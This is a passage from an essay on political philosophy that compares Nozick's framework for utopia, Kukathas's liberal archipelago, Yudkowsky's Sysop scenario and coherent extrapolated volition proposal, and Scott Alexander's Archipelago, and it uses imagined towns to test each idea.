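Bader has two further replies to people who believe that some societies are objectively better than others. First, a society should hardly count as the best for its members unless they can see that it is. If utopia requires their endorsement, a state in utopia will again have nothing to do beyond the minimal functions. Bader admits, however, that people who use an outside standard may have no good reason to ignore preferences about how others live. His second reply is that even if there is an objectively best society, nobody knows exactly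 what it looks like, so we need a way to find out.

### Finding utopia by trial and selection

Nozick's third argument is about how to find out. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that a single kind of society is best for everyone, and compared two ways of looking for it. With a *design device*, someone works out a description of the best society and then builds it. With a *filter device*, one starts with many candidates and eliminates the bad ones. His case for the filter has five steps:

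1. People and their relationships are too complicated for anyone to work out the best society in advance.
2. Rejecting bad candidates generally takes less knowledge than constructing the right one from scratch.
3. Some ideas come only from living in a community, and nobody can predict who will have the best ones, so people have to try them out for real.
4. People leave the communities they dislike, or change them, and each community has to keep its members' voluntary support to survive.
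5. So the best way to find the best society is to let people start, change and leave many communities, which is what the framework allows.

To illustrate the first step, Nozick asked readers to imagine cavemen planning the best possible society for all time. Our reasons for smiling at them may apply to us too. Monks, libertines, capitalists and communists can all still design communities under his framework, but they have to persuade other people to join.

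Nozick expected the results to improve over time. As people get used to better communities, they reject arrangements they would once have accepted, and their ideas for new communities improve too. The process also has an advantage over biological evolution, which can't easily bring back a discarded mutation. People remember failed experiments and can try them again when conditions change.

Nozick applied the same idea to genetic engineering in a footnote. He thought biologists tended to ask which types of people would be best to produce. They could instead run a "genetic supermarket", in which parents choose their children's traits within certain moral limits and no central authority decides the future of humanity.

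The first step depends on who is doing the planning. Nozick doubted that any person or group could draw up a good blueprint for a society of beings as complex as themselves. A superintelligence would be planning for beings much simpler than itself, so his reason, as he stated it, doesn't apply. He also insisted that people must try out ideas instead of simulating them on a computer, which is a good rule as long as the simulations are poor. Keeping the argument in a world with a superintelligence would probably require saying that people's own choices matter for some reason other than the information they provide.

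The fourth step has a problem even among humans. The filter removes communities that can't keep their members, but a community can keep its members either by being a good place to live or by hiding the alternatives from them. How well the filter works therefore depends on how well the central authority protects the right to leave.

Nozick accepted that other filters were possible, though he couldn't think of one in which the filter and the candidates would improve each other as much. He also said that people in his framework would be free to stagnate. Bader uses this against him, arguing that if people are too cautious to try new ways of living, a larger state might speed up the search by paying them to experiment.

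A larger state might also help people who already know what they want. Bader lists several reasons they may stay in a community that isn't best for them. Moving may cost too much, they may wrongly believe that a better community would collapse, or they may be too weak-willed to go. Sometimes everyone would gain from a change that nobody can make alone. For example, forty families may all want to found a new village, but none of them wants to be the first to live in an empty field. It is an empirical question whether a minimal state deals with these problems better than a state that subsidizes moving or organizes the new village, and Bader thinks the answer may vary from place to place.

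Nozick held that rights limit what anyone may do to a person, even for a good cause. But if we want a minimal state because it is the best means to an end, we have a reason to depart from it whenever something else would serve that end better. Singer would accept that. In a passage of his review that the blog post *Peter Singer* (2010) reprints, he argued that utilitarians can readily defend redistribution and a state that does useful things beyond protecting people from force and fraud. He could accept the case for letting people experiment with different communities and still want the state to tax rich communities so that people in poor ones could afford to leave.

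## Kukathas's liberal archipelago

Singer thought a framework for utopia should have a larger state than Nozick's. Kukathas has the opposite objection, since he would prefer no authority above the communities. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), a review of *The Liberal Archipelago*, quotes him admitting sympathy with some forms of anarchism, though he accepts some role for the state.

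### Conscience before autonomy

Many liberals value toleration because it helps people think for themselves. On this view, which the philosopher Will Kymlicka has defended, everyone has an interest in being able to question and change their beliefs. In his book, Kukathas discusses a fisherman in Kelantan, a strongly Muslim state in Malaysia. According to Norton, Kukathas suggests that this man may have an interest in not having his view of the world challenged. Someone who believes that doubt endangers his soul has little use for the freedom to question his beliefs.

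Kukathas thinks people have a more basic interest in not having to act against their conscience. Ruth would hate having to open her shop on the day of rest, and Carlo would hate having to hire servants, even if each finds the other's scruple silly. Neither needs to have examined these beliefs. Most people get theirs from their parents, and a law that makes them violate a belief they have never examined can hurt just as much.

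People often can't follow their conscience by themselves. Ruth's faith requires a congregation, a school and a burial ground, so a law that let her believe whatever she liked but banned her town wouldn't protect her. Kukathas therefore makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. Norton points out that this freedom is valuable even to people who have no interest in freedom. Each association sets and enforces its own rules, and members who won't comply leave or face expulsion. Conscience also justifies the freedom to leave, because making Ruth stay in a congregation she had come to think heretical would wrong her as much as closing it.

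In *Are there any Cultural Rights?*, Kukathas (1992) rejected the idea that cultures have rights. He started from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's argument that if there are any moral rights at all, there is at least one natural right, the equal right of everyone to be free. On Kukathas's view, a community gets its authority from its members and has no right to survive if they drift away.

Kukathas (1998), in *Liberalism and Multiculturalism*, added that groups change with circumstances and are sometimes as large as they are because a government rewards people for belonging to them. California, for example, had recently added Portuguese Americans to its list of official minorities, which gave anyone with some Portuguese ancestry a reason to claim it.

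### Islands with no capital

Political writers have often compared society to a ship or a body. Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, for example, pictures the state as a body with its subjects as the parts. In a talk that appears as Big Think's *Plato and Hobbes*, Kukathas calls both metaphors bad. People on a ship can't get off and have to reach a common destination, so somebody must be in charge. The ship metaphor assumes that a society is closed before anyone asks how to govern it, and it treats diversity only as a range of useful skills.

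Kukathas's alternative is an archipelago of jurisdictions that tolerate one another. These can overlap, so the same person may answer to a church, a town and a trade association. Kukathas (2003) treats political society as one association among others and says it lasts only as long as its members are willing to go along with it.

Acquiescing to an authority is a weaker condition than consenting to it. Carlo consents to the commune's rules if he reads and agrees to them, but he merely acquiesces if he puts up with them because arguing is tiresome. Nearly every lasting state has had acquiescence and few have had everyone's consent. Acquiescence is therefore a realistic account of how states survive, but it is less helpful for explaining why anyone ought to obey them.

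In his 1998 article, Kukathas held that the state should be concerned only with order and peace, and called this outlook "the politics of indifference". He was answering the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought a state could legitimately act to preserve a culture, such as that of French-speaking Quebec, for future generations. Kukathas replied that nobody has a right to a culture's survival. Its members may try to keep it alive, but if they assimilate, the state should let them.

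He also thought that official recognition could start fights. In 1993, immigrants from the former Yugoslavia asked Australia to recognize them as an ethnic Macedonian community. Others who considered themselves Macedonian objected, and the dispute turned violent when the government ruled on who would officially have the name.

Kukathas accepted that a majority culture will tend to absorb smaller ones, and that every state has to use some language and keep some holidays. He compared these features to the color of a building's framework, which has to be some color even though color isn't what a framework is for. Speakers of a minority language might reply that a state's choice of language, unlike the color of a building, can make people lose their jobs.

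He also allowed that peace may require ethnic or religious groups to share power, as in Malaysia's governing coalition of racially based parties. It's hard to see how a state could arrange this without deciding which groups to recognize, which is the sort of decision he wanted it to avoid.

In *Theoretical Foundations of Multiculturalism*, Kukathas places his position on a chart with two scales. One measures whether a society lets different peoples become members, and the other whether it lets them integrate into its way of life. Both run from "forbidden" to "required". Apartheid accepted different groups as members but forbade them to integrate. France comes close to a policy of admitting people but requiring them to become French. Kukathas defends "weak multiculturalism", which tolerates both membership and integration. Anyone may come and assimilate as much or as little as they like. The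 state doesn't push them to conform, and it doesn't support their separate traditions with the money and special rights that strong multiculturalists want.

### Toleration before unity and justice

Kukathas traces liberalism back to the European wars of religion in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. John Locke defended religious toleration, and Pierre Bayle extended it even to people who rejected religion. According to Kukathas, thinkers like these expected deep disagreement to continue and looked for institutions that would let people live with it, while Rousseau and Marx believed conflict could be eliminated. Kukathas sides with the first group and attributes some of the worst horrors of the twentieth century to the longing for social unity.

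Many liberals would agree about religion but say that a society still needs a shared idea of justice. John Rawls, the most influential of them, called justice the first virtue of social institutions. But people disagree about justice as deeply as they do about religion. Ruth thinks it unjust to disinherit a dutiful son, while Carlo thinks it unjust for anyone to inherit anything. A state that enforces one answer takes a side. Kukathas, who wrote that "might always comes clothed in the philosophy of right," thinks the side it takes will reflect who holds power.

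Kukathas therefore accepts illiberal associations. A state that tolerates only groups that encourage their members to think for themselves is tolerating only people who already agree with it about what matters. In his view, a sect that arranges its members' marriages or a town that bans novels can belong in a free society as much as a debating club.

Kukathas conceded that no state is likely to act only as an umpire, because the majority and the powerful will press it to enforce their values. He also admitted that it might seem quixotic to write a whole book about a world that can never exist. He answered that the modern sovereign state only looks natural and inevitable, and that people should remember there are other ways to organize authority.

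### A federation or a union of liberty

Kukathas's *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (2009) uses two imaginary societies to show what toleration leads to. Both forbid anyone to start using or threatening violence against other people or their property. They differ over what to do when a community breaks this rule among its own members.

In the Federation of Liberty, outsiders leave each community alone. They may shelter anyone who escapes, and they don't have to send anyone back, since groups have no right to their members. But they may not go in uninvited to get people out. Kukathas acknowledged that lenders with a local monopoly could keep borrowers working for life to pay off their debts, that children could inherit those debts, and that a community could practice slavery. He also acknowledged that, in principle, every community might reject liberty.

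In the Union of Liberty, outsiders may intervene in a community's affairs. A community can live by strict rules only if its members have explicitly given up the freedoms they lack. Kukathas thought that the Hutterites, a Christian group that holds property in common, might not pass this test. No province could impose tariffs, prohibit drugs or require a particular kind of schooling. The Union needs a court with final authority to decide what liberty requires, when intervention is lawful and who may intervene. Kukathas expected the most powerful groups to gain control of this court.

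Kukathas chose the Federation, though he admitted it was not a happy choice. He believed that nobody should establish a power as a final court of appeal from which no dissent is possible. Bostrom's singleton would be such a power. A strong central power doesn't guarantee liberty either. The founders of the United States wrote what Kukathas considered the most libertarian constitution in the world and still allowed slavery, and Abraham Lincoln would have preserved slavery if that had been necessary to save the Union.

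Kukathas claimed that no third arrangement is possible in theory, but that seems hasty. A court could intervene only when a community locks people in. It would have much less to decide than the Union's court, so people would have less reason to capture it. The libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester also rejects the dilemma. He argues that the Federation isn't libertarian even on a basic understanding of liberty, and that Kukathas is wrong to think a monopoly legal system is inevitable.

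### Why Nozick's state might spoil utopia

A court that only keeps people from being trapped is close to what Nozick proposed, and Kukathas objects to that as well. In *E pluribus plurum*, Kukathas (2011) denied that the minimal state is the framework for utopia and argued that people could achieve Nozick's utopia only without a state.

Mark Friedman's critical review *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, from Natural Rights Libertarian, gives several of Kukathas's reasons. One is that a state has to collect taxes, which could destroy communities that produce little surplus. If Carlo's commune grows only enough food for itself, even a small tax in money would force some members to take paid work outside, and the commune might not survive that.

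The state would also have to decide how easy it should be to leave. It could require only that the town let people go, or it could make the town give each leaver bus fare, or even a share of the land. If leavers can take a large share, a commune that pools everything may go bankrupt when a few people go. If they can take nothing, some will stay only because they can't afford to leave. The state's choice therefore influences which communities survive.

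Kukathas's broadest complaint is that a state has interests of its own. "The state will never be merely a framework," he wrote, because the state also offers people a way of life and can use force to defend it.

Friedman replies that this misses Nozick's argument. Nozick held that a minimal state could arise from anarchy without violating anyone's rights. People would hire agencies to protect them, one agency would come to dominate because protection is a kind of natural monopoly, and after some further steps it would become a minimal state. The bad behavior of actual states doesn't refute this, since Nozick was describing an ideal state. Friedman adds that he knows of no territory where an orderly anarchy protects people's rights.

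The point about ideal states is a fair defense of the minimal state's legitimacy. But Nozick's utopia chapter was supposed to be independent of that argument, and it compared arrangements for the real world, where the way states actually behave matters. Bader's point that the common-ground argument sets no lower limit on the state also gives Kukathas some support.

Friedman's other point is harder to answer. If protection tends toward monopoly, an archipelago with no center may soon acquire one. Kukathas himself agreed with Alexis de Tocqueville that there is always a tendency toward centralization.

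Nozick and Kukathas would permit many of the same communities, but for different reasons:

| | Nozick's framework | Kukathas's archipelago |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Individual rights, with a separate argument that no single community suits everyone | Freedom of conscience, which requires freedom to associate and to leave |
| Role of the center | A minimal state stops attacks, judges disputes and enforces the right to leave | A state may keep the peace, as one association among others with no final authority over them |
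| Property | People own what they justly acquired or received from others | Outsiders respect the property conventions that a community lives by |
| Illiberal groups | They may set strict rules, but the state enforces their members' right to leave | Outsiders tolerate them, and in the Federation may not force them to let people go |
| Success | Each person lives in the community that suits them best | People who disagree live in peace, and nobody has to act against their conscience |

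The difference over property follows from what each thinks libertarians care about most. In a footnote to a later article, Kukathas wrote that their primary commitment is to non-aggression, and therefore to respecting the conventions of property by which people live. He thought Nozick's writing on utopia may have reflected a similar idea. On this view, Mei doesn't have to adopt common ownership, but she should treat the commune's fields as belonging to the commune. This is less helpful where two communities meet and one allows free grazing while the other fences its land.

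### A town that hides the world from its children

Suppose Ruth's town stops teaching its children about anything beyond the valley. The school's maps end at the hills, and adults never mention the commune or the market town. Ruth's daughter grows up there and is content.

The town has done her no wrong by the test of conscience, because she shares her parents' beliefs and nobody makes her do anything she thinks is wrong. A government that made her parents teach her about the market town would be forcing them to act against their conscience.

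In the Federation, Mei's friends may broadcast radio programs into the valley, but the town may jam them. They may also offer to act as the daughter's agents and, if she accepted, could rescue her in self-defense on her behalf. But she would first have to know that there was something to ask for, and they have no right to enter the town to find out what she wants. Kukathas raised these difficulties himself, and recognized that people can lack freedom because nobody has shown them that it is desirable.

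In the Union, a court could order the town to teach geography. It would then have to decide how much geography is enough and when childhood ends, and traditions differ on both. Kukathas observed that all parents restrict their children without their consent and try to shape their desires. Some circumcise their sons or refuse to have their children vaccinated. If the court required consent for all of this, hardly anyone could raise a child, so it would have to decide for every community which forms of upbringing are acceptable.

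Suppose that at sixteen the daughter finds an old newspaper and begins to doubt what she was taught. She wants to leave, but the town locks the gate. She is now the one who has to live against her conscience, and the Federation's rule forbids outsiders to break the lock unless she can get a message out. Kukathas's argument starts from the individual's conscience, but his ban on intervention protects whoever already has power over her.

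In his earlier article, Kukathas described a liberal state as one whose institutions sustain people's freedom to associate and dissociate, and he allowed that upholding the law might require intervening in a group's affairs. Such a state could presumably have opened the gate, which no authority in the Federation has the power to do. An open gate may not do much for someone raised to fear the outside, however, as the philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued about women in such groups.

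### Barry's objection

The political philosopher Brian Barry attacked multiculturalism, including Kukathas's version, in *Culture and Equality* (2001). Times Higher Education's *Discord on the road to harmony* summarizes his view as being that liberal theory doesn't need to change to accommodate cultural diversity, and that diversity has to meet liberal egalitarian principles. Barry was willing to let groups run their own affairs if their members were adults of sound mind and took part voluntarily, but children don't meet either condition.

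If toleration is the supreme value, the state must not intervene when parents keep a child illiterate or refuse her a blood transfusion. Someone who defends toleration out of concern for individuals then has to explain why the parents' conscience matters more than the child's life. Preventing the state from oppressing people also does little for those whose elders are free to oppress them.

Kukathas contributed to *Multiculturalism Reconsidered*, a collection on Barry's book to which Barry wrote a response. Kukathas also answered this kind of objection in his 2009 article, though not in reply to Barry. He argued that establishing a power to do good doesn't guarantee that it will do good. An authority strong enough to rescue children from every bad community could also take them from good ones.

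Kukathas describes how Australia tried for much of the twentieth century to assimilate its Aboriginal population into a mainly British and European society. In those years, officials took many Aboriginal children from their families, often believing this was good for the children. A central authority enforcing the majority's idea of a decent childhood would have had little reason to stop the removals.

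This reply is strong where the majority despises a minority. It is much weaker for the girl behind the locked gate, because the elders of her town have the kind of power that Kukathas said nobody should establish. Their decisions about her life are final. Kukathas could say that a small tyranny does less damage than a large one and is easier to escape. That is often true, but it helps her only if she can get out and has another island to go to.

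In practice, countries often tolerate some of what such communities do and forbid the rest. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1972, the United States has let the Amish, a Christian community that keeps apart from modern life, take their children out of school after the eighth grade. But American courts can order a blood transfusion for a child whose parents refuse one on religious grounds. Barry could point out that ordering transfusions saves lives, and Kukathas could reply that the Amish keep their way of life only as long as the court agrees.

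## Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal for a superintelligent protector and equal shares

Kukathas would rather leave some people trapped in bad communities than set up a power that nobody can resist. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) reached the opposite conclusion about a future with superintelligent machines. He worked for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and most of the document is about how to design the "Friendly AI" he hoped to build, which would help people and not harm them. In one short passage, he guessed what such a machine would do once it was far more powerful than humanity, and called his guess the Sysop Scenario.

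### An operating system for matter

"Sysop" is short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer. A computer's operating system lets each program use its own memory freely and stops it from overwriting another program's. Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence, which he called "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself," doing the same for all the matter in the solar system.

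People could ask the Sysop for almost anything, including to become superintelligent themselves. It would refuse requests that broke any of a few rules of citizenship. Nobody could use it to kill someone, take more than their share of resources, or upload another person (move their mind into a computer) against that person's will.

Otherwise the Sysop would keep out of the way, and someone who hated interference might never notice it. He could do anything with the matter he controlled, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, the attempt would fail, as when a computer reports an illegal operation. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he wanted to show that an all-powerful machine need not meddle.

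In the three towns, the rules would let Carlo's commune pool its property and Ruth's town keep its day of rest. The Sysop would presumably open the locked gate for Ruth's daughter, since holding someone by force is coercion. It's much less clear what the Sysop would do while she was a contented child who had never heard of the other towns.

### Why one protector instead of many

Yudkowsky developed the scenario as a reply to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most people in the novel are software and live in "polises", computers perhaps a few meters across that each hold trillions of minds or more. The polises form a peaceful coalition, an archipelago with no central government, much as Kukathas would want. Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explained why everybody had become peaceful just because they were free, immortal and rich.

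Yudkowsky asked how such a world could come about. Suppose every AI that reaches superintelligence founds a polis, so people can pick whichever idea of friendliness they prefer. Most of these AIs may be good, but if new ones keep appearing, one will eventually be an aggressor and swallow everyone who isn't already protected by another superintelligence. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

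The argument works even if aggressors are rare. If each new superintelligence has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance that none of the first hundred is one is about 37%, and the chance that none of the first five hundred is one is less than 1%. The argument depends on new superintelligences continuing to appear without being vetted first. The existing polises could agree to vet newcomers, but they would have to control every place where somebody might build a superintelligence, and a coalition with that much control would be close to a singleton.

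Perfect defenses would stop the aggressor but create a problem that Yudkowsky thought was even worse. The rulers of an evil polis could create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could break in. In Kukathas's Federation, outsiders can shelter anyone who gets out, but these victims never joined the polis and could never leave it.

Yudkowsky didn't know whether attack or defense would have the advantage at the limits of technology, but he argued that a single protector would be needed either way. If attack has the advantage, someone has to stop aggressors, and if defense does, outsiders can't break into an evil polis, so the protector has to be inside it from the start.

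However, the protector could also turn out bad. If there is a 1% chance of that, everyone has a 1% chance of losing everything, whereas a bad polis in a world of strong defenses would ruin only the people inside it. So the argument favors a single protector only if its makers can be unusually confident that it will be good.

Yudkowsky thought an AI could be trusted with such power. He held that people abuse power because evolution favored ancestors who did, and that an AI wouldn't have the same tendency unless somebody built it in. He also denied that a group of AIs would be more trustworthy than one. People in groups catch each other's mistakes because they excuse their own errors more readily than other people's, and he believed a single AI could be free of that habit. But designers also make honest mistakes, and a second AI built by different people might catch an error that the first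 one's makers had missed.

In August 2001, in the mailing-list thread *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, a critic compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot and objected that such a ruler can't rule well without knowing everyone's preferences. This objection is stronger against a ruler who decides what is good for people than against a machine that waits for requests. Still, Yudkowsky wanted the Sysop to stop anyone from creating an AI on a home computer in order to torment it, which would require knowing what was running on every computer.

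The critic also worried that the Sysop might run into a danger it couldn't handle, and that humanity would die out because it had not been free to spread. A reply in the same thread said that the Sysop would warn everyone and could change its mind if the arrangement turned out to be a mistake.

### A prediction that depends on its consequences

The reply also said that the scenario would happen only if a Friendly AI judged it best, and Yudkowsky insisted on this too. In his view, the programmers wouldn't get to choose between a Sysop and a coalition of polises, and shouldn't write either into the AI. The AI would work out which was better from its moral principles and facts that nobody yet knew.

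Yudkowsky gave examples of what could change the answer. If someone showed that the aggressor and the evil polis weren't real dangers, or that a Sysop wouldn't help with them, his reason for expecting a Sysop would be gone. The AI would also have to allow many independent civilizations if no single entity can be trusted with power, if relying on one protector is too risky, or if people who hate living under a Sysop would suffer more in total than the victims of evil polises.

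Yudkowsky called all of these factual statements. Most of them are, but one is the claim that imposing any single moral rule on everyone is morally unacceptable, and it's hard to see what observation could settle that.

Nozick based the limits of his minimal state on rights, so no discovery about consequences could enlarge it. The Sysop's role depends on its predictions and could grow or shrink as they change.

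Yudkowsky also gave communities a much smaller role than Nozick did. In his scenario, the basic unit is a person with a share, and people may or may not form communities. He allowed that they might live in many communities, each with its own rules running on top of the Sysop's like a "skin" on software, which would look a lot like Nozick's framework for utopia. But he strongly doubted that this would happen, because it didn't seem strange enough to be a real future.

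### A six-billionth of the solar system

Some people feared that only the rich would benefit from superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that a friendly superintelligence wouldn't care about anybody's money. In his scenario, it first develops nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule, and becomes the Sysop. It then sends tiny machines across the Earth and offers everyone the choice to upload and receive "a six-billionth share of the Solar System", or to stay on Earth, perhaps only until they have thought it over. About six billion people were alive in 2001.

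The solar system has a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so each share would be about 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, roughly a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Almost all of each share would be part of the Sun.

Yudkowsky called the people who stay behind "pedestrians". They are slower than everyone else and get rained on, but they still have rights, and you can't run them over. He proposed a test for whether they should get the Earth. If the fraction of humanity that stays is at least as large as the Earth's fraction of the solar system's mass, it seems fair to leave the planet to them. He didn't put numbers on this, but it is easy to do. The Earth has about three millionths of the mass, so

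6,000,000,000 × 0.000003 = 18,000 people.

The population of a small town would be enough if the Sun is counted. If only the planets count, the Earth is about one part in 447, and more than 13 million people would have to stay.

The test is whether leaving the Earth to the pedestrians is fair to everyone else, not whether the pedestrians get a good deal. If 60 million people stayed, 1% of humanity, their shares by mass would come to about 3,300 Earths, and they would get one. Many of them might be happy with that, since they would be staying for this particular planet. But people who upload might also care about Jerusalem or their parents' graves, and a rule that measures everything by mass can't take this into account.

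The Sysop would also monitor Earth and stop anyone there from building an evil polis or forcibly absorbing the other pedestrians.

### How to stop people from copying themselves into poverty

Minds that run on computers can copy themselves very quickly, which makes equal shares hard to maintain. Suppose Ruth and Carlo are the only two people, each with half of everything, and they divide everything again whenever somebody new appears. Carlo makes eight copies of himself. There are now ten people, so Ruth has a tenth, and Carlo and his copies have the rest. Ruth's only defense is to copy herself too, and soon nobody has enough to live on. Yudkowsky joked that humanity could clone itself into poverty within three seconds, and noted that Eric Drexler had raised the problem in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology.

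In a footnote, Yudkowsky suggested dividing the mass once, among the people alive at the time, and tracking ownership from then on. Carlo's copies would then have to live on Carlo's half, and Ruth would lose nothing.

That protects Ruth but not the copies, because Carlo could split his half among so many of them that each could barely think. Yudkowsky therefore required anyone who created a new citizen to give them a minimum endowment, which he called Minimum Living Space. If Carlo's share is worth a thousand minimum endowments, he can create at most 999 people and keep one endowment for himself. Yudkowsky suggested that the minimum might be enough computing power to think at full speed and form new memories until the end of the universe, or until mining probes came back from another star.

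Yudkowsky put this forward to show that the problem could be solved, and said there might be a more obvious answer. If new resources became available faster than anyone could copy themselves, no rule would be needed.

The footnote partly resembles Nozick's theory of property in that, after the first day, what you own depends on what others have given you or traded with you. But Nozick didn't propose starting from equal shares, and whether equal shares are just is a separate question. The minimum endowment also means the Sysop would have to do something Nozick's minimal state doesn't do, which is forbid someone with too little property from having a child, even though the child would not be taking anything from anyone else.

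### What influenced the scenario

Yudkowsky credited Egan and Drexler as his sources. He took the polises from Egan's *Diaspora*, though he argued against the way they were governed, and the copying problem from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalled that reading *Diaspora* started him thinking about building an AI around what people want.

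The 2001 document doesn't list Nozick in its references or recommended reading, and the 2004 paper doesn't mention him. But in 2004 Yudkowsky described his younger self as a "protected memory" libertarian, someone who would forbid even the slightest touch without the other person's consent. He could have got this idea from Nozick, from other libertarians or from thinking about computers.

People discussing the same topics online did connect the scenario with libertarianism. In August 2001, a poster using the name Reason, in *RE: Stem Cell Debate*, called the scenario a technological version of his own view that a libertarian society can't exist unless someone coerces everyone who tries to set up a different kind of society. That overstates what the Sysop would do, since it would have no reason to stop people from willingly joining a strict commune. A year later, in *re: Liberty vs Utopia*,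 Graps (2002) quoted Nozick in reply to a request for reading on whether libertarianism and utopianism can coexist. Her post shows that someone in these circles knew his work on utopia, but it was written too late to be evidence of the scenario's origins.

### Asking what humanity would want

In 2001, Yudkowsky already regarded doing what individuals ask as a stopgap. He wanted the AI to work out a better morality from the ways of thinking that all humans share. Where these left a question of fairness open, he would settle it by a majority vote of humanity. In 2004, he made the combined wishes of humanity the starting point.

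His 2004 proposal relies on a distinction between what people choose and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his *volition* is box B. A superintelligence could take this much further by estimating what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster and had become the person he would like to be. The coherent extrapolated volition of humanity is what everyone's idealized wishes have in common, after the AI also accounts for how people would influence one another as they matured.

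Yudkowsky thought that a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, and that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. He decided almost immediately that such rules should not be fixed at the start, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace the system with a better one.

Yudkowsky considered giving everyone their own wish instead, which is closer to the 2001 scenario. He thought this could be a sensible final arrangement but objected to starting there. Someone has to decide who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. If the programmers build in the answers, nobody can correct them later, because separate individuals have no way to revise the system as a whole. He called the split a one-way hatch, because humanity acting together could choose to divide into separate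 domains, but the domains couldn't then choose to reunite.

Babies were Yudkowsky's hardest case. If the AI extrapolated the wishes of a six-month-old in isolation, the baby might never become a recognizable human being, because only its parents expect it to grow into one. He guessed that most people would want to prevent this, but a rule against any interference without consent might require the AI to allow it. He didn't want to settle the question himself.

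The drawback is that nobody has a guaranteed share or right any more. Yudkowsky admitted that a selfish majority might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, which is the evil polis that the Sysop was supposed to prevent. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would produce a bill of rights anyway. As a safeguard, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it.

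Christian Rovner, who sent in questions about the proposal, was uncomfortable that it could coerce people. He said his own libertarianism was about not imposing one's will on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a system that allows coercion, but said he wasn't sure and that his design left more room to correct a mistake.

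That is the best argument for the change, but it assumes that humanity as a whole would keep its options open. Yudkowsky also thought it possible that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to exclude the other 20% from the process. The excluded people would have no share to fall back on and no say in any later revision, so the arrangement would be irreversible for them too.

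## Scott Alexander's Archipelago and later proposals for separate communities

By 2004 Yudkowsky had moved from giving everyone a share to working out what humanity as a whole would want. In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a new case for letting people live in separate communities. His essay was about ordinary politics, not AI, but readers of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, were still arguing about it years later.

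Alexander (2014), in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, began with a problem for the usual liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm someone else. If only violence and theft count as harm, the rule misses many less direct harms. For example, more people will smoke if they keep seeing a cigarette billboard. Alexander himself was on a diet and couldn't resist the open boxes of donuts that colleagues left in the doctors' lounge.

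If indirect harms count too, everyone can point to one. Opponents of gay marriage claim that it spreads disease, and opponents of religious schools claim that they produce bigots. Each side then has to win an argument about the facts, and such arguments rarely end. Religious toleration worked because Catholics and Protestants could live in peace without settling who was right. Alexander wanted the same arrangement for whole ways of life.

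### The wizard's rules

Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals an undiscovered archipelago and gives a free ship to anyone with enough like-minded friends to form a self-sustaining colony. Conservatives start towns that allow only wholesome films, libertarians start towns without business regulations, and dieters start towns without donuts in the lounge. Each town has a charter and whatever form of government its founders like, including absolute monarchy.

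The wizard doesn't want to rule, but he gradually adds some rules. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) has them in this order:

1. Communities may not make war on one another. The wizard could strike down aggressors himself, but he thinks it more natural for the communities to form a united government, UniGov, and pay for an army that stops invasions.
2. Communities may not damage others from a distance. If some of them emit so much carbon that global warming threatens the rest, UniGov makes them stop, by force if necessary.
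3. Nobody may push information into a community that doesn't want it. Each community decides how much contact it has with the outside, so nobody can bring televisions to people who have chosen to live without technology.
4. Anyone may leave. A young lesbian in a conservative Christian town can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free flight to a community that suits her. If anyone threatens her or her family to keep her there, UniGov destroys the town.
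5. Every child must take a class with a UniGov teacher, who describes the other communities and explains how to ask to leave. UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing.
6. People who exploit a community by moving pay for it. If parents settle in a high-tax town for its excellent schools and leave once their children have grown up, UniGov makes them pay higher taxes in their new home.

A person who fits in nowhere can always go to the capital, which UniGov runs as an inoffensive neutral place and which admits everyone.

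Alexander called UniGov "the perfect minarchist night watchman state", meaning a minimal state, except for its rules about children and taxes. Its ban on unwanted information also departs from Nozick, who let missionaries try to persuade anybody. UniGov's army would keep them out of any town that didn't want to hear from them. Each community makes this choice as a whole, so if Ruth's town refuses all broadcasts, a neighbor who wants to listen has to move.

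A town can refuse any outside message except the compulsory class. Alexander saw that an abused child might not know that escape was possible, or might believe that wanting it was wicked, and he offered the class as a practical but imperfect solution. In Ruth's daughter's school, it would teach that the commune and the market town exist. But somebody at UniGov has to decide what counts as a fair picture of the world, and Kukathas feared that a central court would abuse that kind of power. Alexander's archipelago resembles Kukathas's Federation in letting towns live by strict rules, but it treats children more as Kukathas's Union does.

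Alexander wrote that UniGov would punish a community for trapping people by burning the city and salting the field, which would kill the people UniGov was supposed to free. He was probably joking, but any protector needs a way to punish the jailers without also harming their captives.

Alexander realized that the tax on exploitative moves is hard to apply fairly. A woman who fled a town that oppressed her shouldn't have to support it, even if it paid for her schooling. He suggested the money might go to UniGov instead. This would still discourage people from exploiting the town, but it would no longer compensate the town, and the woman would still have to pay to leave.

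UniGov, the Archipelago's central government, might grow larger still. In a passage about racial separatists, Alexander imagined separate black and white communities, with a strong central government to keep them from hurting each other and taxes to move money from richer communities to poorer ones. Singer could support this arrangement more easily than Nozick could.

### Where Alexander got the idea

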